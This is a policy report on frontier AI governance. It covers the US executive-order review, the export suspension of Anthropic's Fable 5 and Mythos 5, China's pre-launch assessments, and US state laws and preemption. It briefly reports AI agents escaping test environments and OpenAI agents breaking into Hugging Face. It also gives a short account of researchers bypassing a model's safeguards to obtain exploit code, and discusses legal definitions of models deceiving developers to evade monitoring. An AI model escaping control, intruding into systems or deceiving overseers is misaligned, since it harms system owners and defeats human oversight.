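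One reply is that a leading host state can bind many frontier developers at once. If the United States held back a single company's model, the relevant L would be that company's lead over its nearest American competitor, which might be a matter of weeks. If a rule held back all American developers, L would be their lead over foreign ones. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls international governance critical for dealing with competition between AI companies, but national law can deal with much of it where the companies are in the same country.

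This reply is sound while the lead lasts, but a long hold could help foreign developers catch up. The United States can use it, and perhaps China can in fields where Chinese developers are ahead, but hardly any other country can.

Some safeguards protect a country whatever other countries do. Hospitals and power companies that fix security flaws in their software are safer from hackers, whether they use a foreign or domestic model. Laboratories that check orders for synthetic DNA make it harder to build a pathogen with any model's help. Protecting model weights from theft also preserves a country's lead, so people who worry most about the AI race with other countries should favour it. None of these measures requires a developer to slow down much.

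The same point applies to most of the six tasks. A duty to report incidents takes some staff time, and pre-release tests can take days or weeks if officials get access early. Fines and damages fall on developers that break the rules or cause harm, and don't delay anyone else. The race argument is therefore a strong objection to a long pause by a country with a short lead, but a quite weak one to oversight in general. Its supporters can rightly answer that many small burdens add up, but they would have to show that the total is large compared with L.

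The race argument also rests on the assumption that rivals would not show restraint even if one country did so first. A government that controls its own developers is in a better position to ask rivals for restraint, since it can offer something in return, but neither the United States nor China has yet tested this with a binding limit on frontier models.

### What coordination costs

A country may have reasons to act alone even when cooperation is possible. Bengio and colleagues think the four cross-border problems are harder to solve without international coordination, but they also list several of its drawbacks. Coordination limits national sovereignty and reduces experimentation with different rules. Negotiations between countries with different priorities and values can drag on, and the result may leave each country less able to adapt the rules to its own economy, culture and institutions.

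Losing the chance to experiment may be the most serious of these drawbacks at present. Nobody knows which safety rules for frontier models work best, and if California and the EU try different ones, others can compare the results. A single world standard adopted too early could spread a mistake everywhere. Sovereignty is a weaker objection for countries that host no developers, because they have little control over frontier AI to give up.

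*Should artificial intelligence governance be centralised?* finds a similar trade-off in the history of other international regimes. A central body has advantages in efficiency and political power, but it may be slow and brittle, and strict rules make it harder to persuade states to join. Roberts and colleagues would rather strengthen the existing weak set of institutions and improve coordination between them. They consider this more realistic, and flexible enough for a technology that changes quickly.

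Ansari observes that the system against money laundering relies on banks to check their customers under national law, much as AI providers could check theirs, and that it copes with cross-border evasion only because countries also built shared institutions to assess one another and exchange intelligence. Building that system took about thirty years, and it now covers more than 200 jurisdictions. Governments overseeing AI could begin by exchanging incident reports, which requires no common rulebook and still lets each country experiment.

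## What can the US federal government and China require of their own developers?

As the main host states, the United States and China could learn of an incident, or stop a dangerous release, sooner than anyone else. The US federal government has no statute written for frontier models and relies on voluntary arrangements, backed by older laws that it has recently begun to apply more broadly. China, by contrast, requires companies to register a chatbot and assess its security before offering it to the public, but officials wrote those rules mainly to control content.

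### How a model reaches the US government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. An executive order is the president's instruction to federal agencies, and it cannot by itself create new legal duties for private companies. This one, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days for examining the most capable models. The process has five steps:

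1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials use classified benchmarks to assess the model's abilities in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, makes the decision after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days.
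4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer decides when to release the model to everyone else.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so officials could see it well over a month before its general release. In May, Trump abandoned an earlier draft that, according to Tom's Hardware, would have given them 90 days.

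The executive order does not specify what happens if officials conclude that a model is too dangerous. They can tell the developer, but the order gives them no power to delay the release or demand changes. It also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. Developers do not break any rule if they never start the process.

The trigger is also narrow. The benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be "covered" for being able to help someone build a biological weapon. And because the benchmarks are classified, a company cannot work out in advance whether its model will qualify, as it could with a threshold of training computation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the review may be too short to find the risks, and that it is unclear who will pay for some of the new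 work.

By September the framework existed, but the government had not published it. In a letter dated 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what participating companies have agreed to or how officials decide who gets a model early.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) said the executive order was voluntary in form but had mandatory implications. The order was the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. Ten days after Trump signed it, his government showed what could happen to a company that declined an informal request.

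### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June (*Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 was for the public and had strong classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations to use in defending computer networks.

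Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report.

Accounts differ about what came next. In *Scoop* (Axios, 2026), an official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said officials had asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both this account and Anthropic's. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions no such request. It says officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass,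 and calls the dispute a misunderstanding.

The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026), Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

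The directive did not bar Americans from using either model, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners in time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the directive also covered foreigners in the United States.

Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, removing the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for recipients on a list of approved organisations. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that he had concluded there were adequate safeguards against the model reaching the wrong people. The version with fewer safeguards returned first, apparently because the government could name its users. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), the remaining controls ended on 30 June, 18 days after they began.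 Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. But it also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government obtained promises that went well beyond fixing this flaw. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes early access for government testers and computing power for their research.

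Much of this resembles what the executive order had asked companies to offer voluntarily. But a promise that a company makes to get its product back on the market is only technically voluntary.

It is doubtful that the shutdown made anyone safer. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If so, removing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. But Anthropic had an interest in this result, and its tests repeated the examples in one report, which does not show what the bypass might have achieved against harder targets. The government could have answered with its own evidence, but most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic.

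### Is using a model an export?

Export law restricts the movement of sensitive goods, software and technical information to other countries. It also covers "deemed exports", which occur when someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Tech Policy Press points out that an export could therefore take place while both an AI model and its user are in the United States.

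The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. It usually lists the items for which exporters need a licence, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter that imposes the requirement immediately. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before Lutnick used one against Anthropic.

He relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows BIS to require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of being diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

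Neither provision clearly covers access to a chatbot. Suppose a customer in Canada sends a question to Fable 5. The model stays on a server, and the customer receives only the answer, not the weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it would be a considerable stretch to call this a "release" of the model. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, that companies rely on when they let foreigners use software remotely.

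Congress has been considering a bill to extend export law to remote access, and the House passed it in January. That suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover remote access.

The government's best reply is probably that repeated access to a model allows distillation, which can pass on some of what the weights contain. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes ordinary finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code.

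Rozenshtein considers another theory, under which the model's answers are the controlled technology. An answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might qualify. This theory fits the government's worry better, but it would more easily justify restricting particular answers than blocking every foreign user. To defend the wider ban, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

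The legal basis is therefore plausible for a narrow restriction but rather weak for the one Lutnick imposed. The breadth of his restriction is the hardest part to defend, because it turned a rule about military intelligence in a few countries into a licence requirement for every foreigner. Mayer Brown found no precedent for that.

The administration has other options, but each has its own difficulty. Emergency sanctions law reaches some cloud services, but it exempts "informational materials", which might include what a model writes. BIS could instead publish a control that applies to any model above stated technical limits. Mayer Brown suggests doing this through a temporary category in the export lists. According to the Harvard essay, BIS probably could not have relied on the lists, because the administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that added model weights to them. With a published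 control, developers would at least know which models were covered. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court to strike down the directive (The Next Web, 2026).

### Speed, secrecy and review

The government acted three days after the models came out, faster than any legislature could have, and Anthropic complied within hours. But US officials had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, and the law set no point at which they had to approve or reject the model. The decisive intervention therefore came too late, after customers had started to depend on it.

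BIS moved quickly partly because it skipped the usual consultation. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the letter and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026). An urgent threat can justify skipping their review for a few days, but this directive stood for 18 days and could have lasted indefinitely, because it was to remain in force until BIS revised or withdrew it (Cyber Security News).

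Secrecy made the government's reasons hard to judge. Sacks described an emergency caused by one bypass, but an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences. The regulation cited in the letter concerned foreign military intelligence. These reasons could all be true, but they call for different remedies. A new classifier fixes a bypass, and extra time helps defenders. Neither requires a ban that covers a company's own foreign engineers.

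Publishing the bypass would have helped attackers, which was a good reason to keep it secret, but that reason does not extend to the standard the government applied. Just Security argued that private directives leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat, and asked Commerce to explain whether similar models would face similar limits. Developers still had no published rule they could use to predict the next letter.

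No independent party reviewed the decision before it took effect. The Commerce Department issued the directive, took part in testing the repair and decided when to lift the controls. Kessler, when asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, pointed to the department's testing unit (then CAISI, now CAISSI). Yet Anthropic reported that researchers from the same unit had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong. The two accounts may concern different times or different questions, and an independent reviewer could have established which.

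The lack of a published standard also made it hard to rule out that the government was punishing a company it disliked. Earlier in 2026 the administration had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the record behind that decision as "slim". Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Officials may have had better evidence than they released, so this does not prove that they were retaliating. But a power the government can use this selectively gives every developer a reason to stay on good terms with the administration.

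Anthropic did not object to the idea of a government veto. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties two days before the letter arrived, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. Rozenshtein similarly concludes that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should give it a defined process with real standards.

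Until it does, the threat of another letter gives developers some reason to follow the voluntary framework. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, another developer limited a new release to trusted partners at the government's request. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the executive order.

This threat is limited, because an export directive shuts a model down in the United States only if the company cannot tell Americans from foreigners. A developer with a reliable nationality check could obey the next directive and keep serving American customers, including any who are criminals.

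### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After AI agents escaped from their test environments over the summer, the administration turned to AI companies' own controls. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent board members in charge of the results.

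The Accord covers more than the executive order does. It addresses biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and it applies from training onward. It also commits companies to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The executive order focuses on people who misuse a model, but this clause also covers a model that causes harm without anyone telling it to.

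The Accord has no legal force, however. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and that it brings no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, so each company can choose who examines it. The auditors report to the company's own board, and the quoted terms do not require anyone to send the findings to the government or to delay a model that fails. Independent audits can still reveal problems that the company missed, and a board that ignores a written warning may find it harder to defend itself later. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the four steps into law.

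On the same day, Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. Gizmodo reported in October that Trump had chosen Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, which is named after the new term.

A body of this kind can coordinate agencies and settle who speaks for the government, which would have been useful in June. But a president cannot give it more power over companies than Congress has granted the executive branch. It will matter most if it can decide when departments such as Commerce use their existing powers.

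### The FTC and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can compel companies to provide information. It can issue civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas, and go to court if a company refuses. It can also order companies to file special reports, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. These powers make it better placed than the NSA is under the executive order to learn what a reluctant developer knows. An official confirmed to Reuters in September that the FTC was investigating AI developers including Anthropic and OpenAI.

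Investigations often end without a case. If the FTC finds unfair or deceptive conduct, the usual outcome is a consent order, in which the company accepts conditions that often last 20 years. A company that breaks them can face civil penalties. The conditions can also apply to the technology itself. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app maker, delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed using its customers' pictures.

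The FTC might give the Accord some legal effect, because a company that advertises independent audits and does not carry them out could be deceiving its customers. The agency would have to show that the claim was misleading and mattered to customers, which may be difficult when the promise is as loosely worded as "robust internal controls". A developer can also keep every promise and still release a dangerous model, and consumer law gives the FTC no general authority to decide whether a frontier model is safe enough to train or sell.

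Congressional committees can hold hearings and subpoena documents and testimony, but individual members can only request information. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked what tests the Anthropic directive was based on, whether other models had the same capability, and what the company had to do to get the restriction lifted. Another question, central to the legal dispute, was whether Commerce had followed the interagency process, with public notice, that the Export Control Reform Act sets out for identifying emerging technologies.

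At the July hearing, Kessler said the directive rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, but he would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Members from both parties questioned BIS's approach. They had some leverage because BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

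Hearings and letters can make officials explain themselves, but they tend to come after the decision. Congress could do far more by passing a law. The Congressional Research Service lists mandatory testing before release among Congress's options, and notes that one bill already proposes it for certain models.

### What China requires before a public launch

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Companies must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the process with its local offices. In practice, a general-purpose chatbot must complete this process before it can open to the public, though officials call it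 a filing and not a licence.

China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the details of the assessment in 2024 and later turned them into a national standard. The company checks samples of its training data for illegal material, then tests the model with questions covering 31 risks. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. The risks include threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy, but not a model deceiving its testers or escaping their control.

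These tests give Chinese officials a fixed point before launch at which a company must show results, which American officials lack. The tests are less useful as evidence about severe risks, because a model could easily pass the content test and still be able to break into a bank's computer systems.

The CAC shares enforcement with other authorities, including the police and the industry ministry. They can inspect a service and require its provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. A service that fails the assessment does not complete its registration. If a running service produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. Authorities can issue warnings and order changes, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses to comply or the breach is serious.

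China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. It mentions AI for the first time and commits the state to supporting research and improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. This gives regulators a basis for more detailed rules, but it does not specify which tests a frontier developer must run or when it must stop. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. A large developer could easily pay that, so suspension is the more serious threat.

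The newest rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally, such as AI companions. The CAC's December 2025 draft of these rules required services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. It also required larger services to undergo a security assessment. These measures address serious harms to users who become dependent on a system, rather than the risk that developers lose control of it.

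Chinese officials do recognise the second danger. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee updated in September 2025, discusses both loss of control and the use of AI to make weapons. But the framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. China's binding AI rules still cover chatbot output in much more detail than the actions of autonomous systems.

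### Stopping a release and stopping a training run

China has clearer power than the United States to stop a release. A provider cannot lawfully launch a chatbot for the mainland public until it has completed the required assessment and registration, and officials can suspend the chatbot afterwards. In the United States, a developer may launch without permission, and the federal government must then find a law that applies if it wants to intervene. Its use of export law against Anthropic worked because the company complied immediately and the government withdrew the restriction before any court had ruled on its legality.

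China's advantage is smaller for models with published weights. The Interim Measures regulate services to the mainland public, so they probably don't cover a company that only publishes the weights or offers the model only abroad. American law has a similar gap. Export rules generally exempt technology that is already public, so BIS would have to act before the developer published the weights.

Neither country requires a developer to get a safety licence before it trains a frontier model. China's Interim Measures exclude research and development that a company does not offer to the public. Separate Chinese rules on research ethics, in force since December 2023, come closer to a licence because they require a committee to review sensitive projects. Outside experts must conduct a second review of some types, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger health or safety.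 A committee can suspend work it has approved. But the institution doing the research usually appoints the committee, and the rules were not written to address the dangers of frontier training.

In the United States, a directive covering model weights could disrupt training without banning it. Rozenshtein points out that it would cut off employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem. An American-only team could continue training. The government could also try to use emergency powers, but none of them sets a test for when a training run is too dangerous.

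Beijing could do more than its legal texts suggest. In November 2020 Chinese authorities halted the share sale of the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder had criticised regulators. A Chinese AI company would be very unlikely to refuse an informal instruction to stop training, whatever the Interim Measures require. An American company might refuse, as Anthropic reportedly did before the letter came, and it could ask a judge to intervene. Beijing can therefore probably stop a training run faster than Washington can, if someone tells officials there is a reason to stop it.

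## Can American states act where Washington does not?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, but three states have. California came first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, as a stricter version of SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version the following March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

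The three laws share much of their wording and cover the same companies. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The table below compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the January bill that set out the rewritten RAISE Act.

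| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; protect whistleblowers | Same, without the whistleblower rules; also file a disclosure statement every two years | Same as California; also file a disclosure statement every year |
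| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
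| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

California is itself a host state, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. New York and Illinois rely more on their markets. New York's law applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state.

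### Promises that a state can enforce

The main duty in all three laws is to produce a safety framework, in which a developer explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what precautions it takes and how it protects unreleased model weights. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

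None of the laws sets an acceptable level of risk or a minimum set of precautions. The developer writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But if it breaks its framework or misleads the public about following it, the attorney general can sue. The threat of a lawsuit makes the state laws stronger than the White House Accord, which has no legal force, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

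*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, compared these laws with other proposals and found that the bills closest to existing industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. Staying close to industry practice probably made the three laws easier to pass, but it also means they require little of a developer that had already published a framework voluntarily.

The penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and a far smaller share for the leading developers, though a company could commit several violations. The penalty clauses also cover only large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report critical incidents but faces no civil penalty under these clauses if it doesn't.

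The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than it sounds. Loss of control and theft of model weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. The only category that does not require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

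In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. No injuries have been reported, so the duty to report the attack under SB 53 would probably have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. A developer could reasonably argue either side of that question.

The laws give officials some information about unreleased models. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The company writes the summary, and three months is a long time in frontier development, but the federal government has no equivalent right.

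No state can use these laws to stop a dangerous model. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills. New York and Illinois do forbid large developers to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement mostly covers the company's ownership, addresses and contacts, and the fine for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

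By December 2026 only California's law had taken effect, so no developer could yet have faced a penalty under the other two. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well California's reporting system works, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027.

### Why only Illinois requires an audit

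California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also had one, but CSIS reports that it met fierce opposition and was dropped. Both states now ask developers only to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators.

Illinois kept the audit requirement. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year, give it access to unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These terms are better than the Accord's, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and it isn't clear that enough competent auditors exist.

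The audit checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its own framework, but does not have to establish whether the model is safe. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass, although the published report might make the weakness easier to see.

Two other California bills deal with outside assessors. In their original 2025 versions, SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency.

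### What it takes to displace a state law

The Trump administration has opposed most state regulation of AI and has tried several ways to override it. Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails over state law. Federal law includes the Constitution, treaties, statutes and the regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress has given them.

An executive order only instructs federal agencies, so it doesn't normally override state law. The president cannot cancel California's SB 53 by signing an order unless the Constitution or a statute gives him the power to do so, and no statute clearly does.

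Preemption is easiest to establish when Congress writes it into a statute, for example by providing that no state may require audits of AI developers. This is called express, or statutory, preemption. If the statute does not address preemption, a court may still find it implied, perhaps because Congress regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state law. Conflict preemption is a form of implied preemption that applies when a company cannot obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

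If a federal statute required developers to keep certain test results secret and a state required them to publish them, nobody could obey both, so the federal statute would override the state's rule. But if the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours and the state's were 24, a developer could meet both by reporting within 24 hours. Someone challenging the state's deadline would then have to show that it obstructed a federal purpose.

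All of these arguments require a federal law. Without one on frontier AI, the administration has to rely on older statutes or argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdens trade between states.

### From the Senate vote to Colorado

The most direct attempt to block state AI laws came in 2025, when a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

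Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" also lose access to part of the funding from BEAD, a federal broadband expansion programme. Neither measure repeals a state law. The task force still has to persuade a judge, and a state that can do without the money can keep its law.

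On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework would bind nobody unless Congress enacted it.

Colorado became the main test case. Its 2024 AI Act covered discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire, rather than frontier AI. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May, based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

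The lawsuits may have sped up this change, but they were not the only cause. Polis had expressed doubts about the Act when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it. The replacement left the legal question unanswered, so other states know that they could face a lawsuit but not whether it would succeed.

On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement that describes a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law and does not bind a court, so EPIC is right if the FTC claims that the statement alone displaces state law. But the FTC can still argue in court that an existing federal statute preempts it.

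That argument seems weaker against the frontier laws than against Colorado's. The executive order had asked the FTC to consider state laws that force AI models to change truthful answers, on the theory that such laws conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices. SB 53 requires companies to publish documents and report incidents, but doesn't regulate their models' answers. It also forbids companies to mislead the public about their safety practices, which is close to what the FTC itself demands.

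### A letter to Utah

The administration opposed a frontier AI bill in Utah while it was still before the legislature. HB 286, written by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required developers with at least $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans, including plans to protect children who use popular chatbots. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

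A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and Fiefia later said he had withdrawn it.

The letter had no legal force, and the administration could send it without arguing that federal law preempted the bill. It probably contributed to the bill's failure in a legislature led by the president's own party, though it may not have been the only reason. Such pressure is less useful in states that the president's party does not lead. Illinois's Democratic governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 five months later and complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation,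 as Capitol News Illinois reported.

Fiefia suffered no obvious political damage. In June he beat a sitting Republican state senator in the primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Voters may have had other reasons to choose him, but his win will make the next Republican who considers a similar bill less afraid of a White House letter.

### One rulebook or several

On 1 December Fiefia debated preemption with Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, and Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports their arguments.

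Fiefia called states "laboratories of democracy", whose experiments give Congress examples to build on. He wants states to keep authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This is a concession, since he wrote a frontier safety bill himself, but it is consistent if he sees state frontier laws as a substitute until Congress acts. He strongly opposes a temporary freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

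Butler would also accept a national law, as long as it matches the strongest existing state protections. Congress would not need to cancel state laws in advance, because ordinary conflict preemption could resolve any direct clash.

Schruers wants one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. He gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they can keep to do it. He also warned that the cost of inconsistent rules falls most heavily on smaller businesses and could lead some services to leave a state.

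Schruers's case is persuasive for consumer laws of this kind, but much less so for the three frontier laws. Small businesses do not train models above the threshold, and most of the duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. A large developer can also comply with all three laws by reporting within 72 hours, hiring an auditor and filing two short statements. His argument would be stronger if ten more states passed frontier laws with different definitions of an incident or incompatible audit standards.

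The three laws already make some allowance for a national standard. California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of their own reporting rules. Illinois's allowance covers its whole Act, but only if the federal rule also requires comparable independent audits.

### The FRONTIER Act

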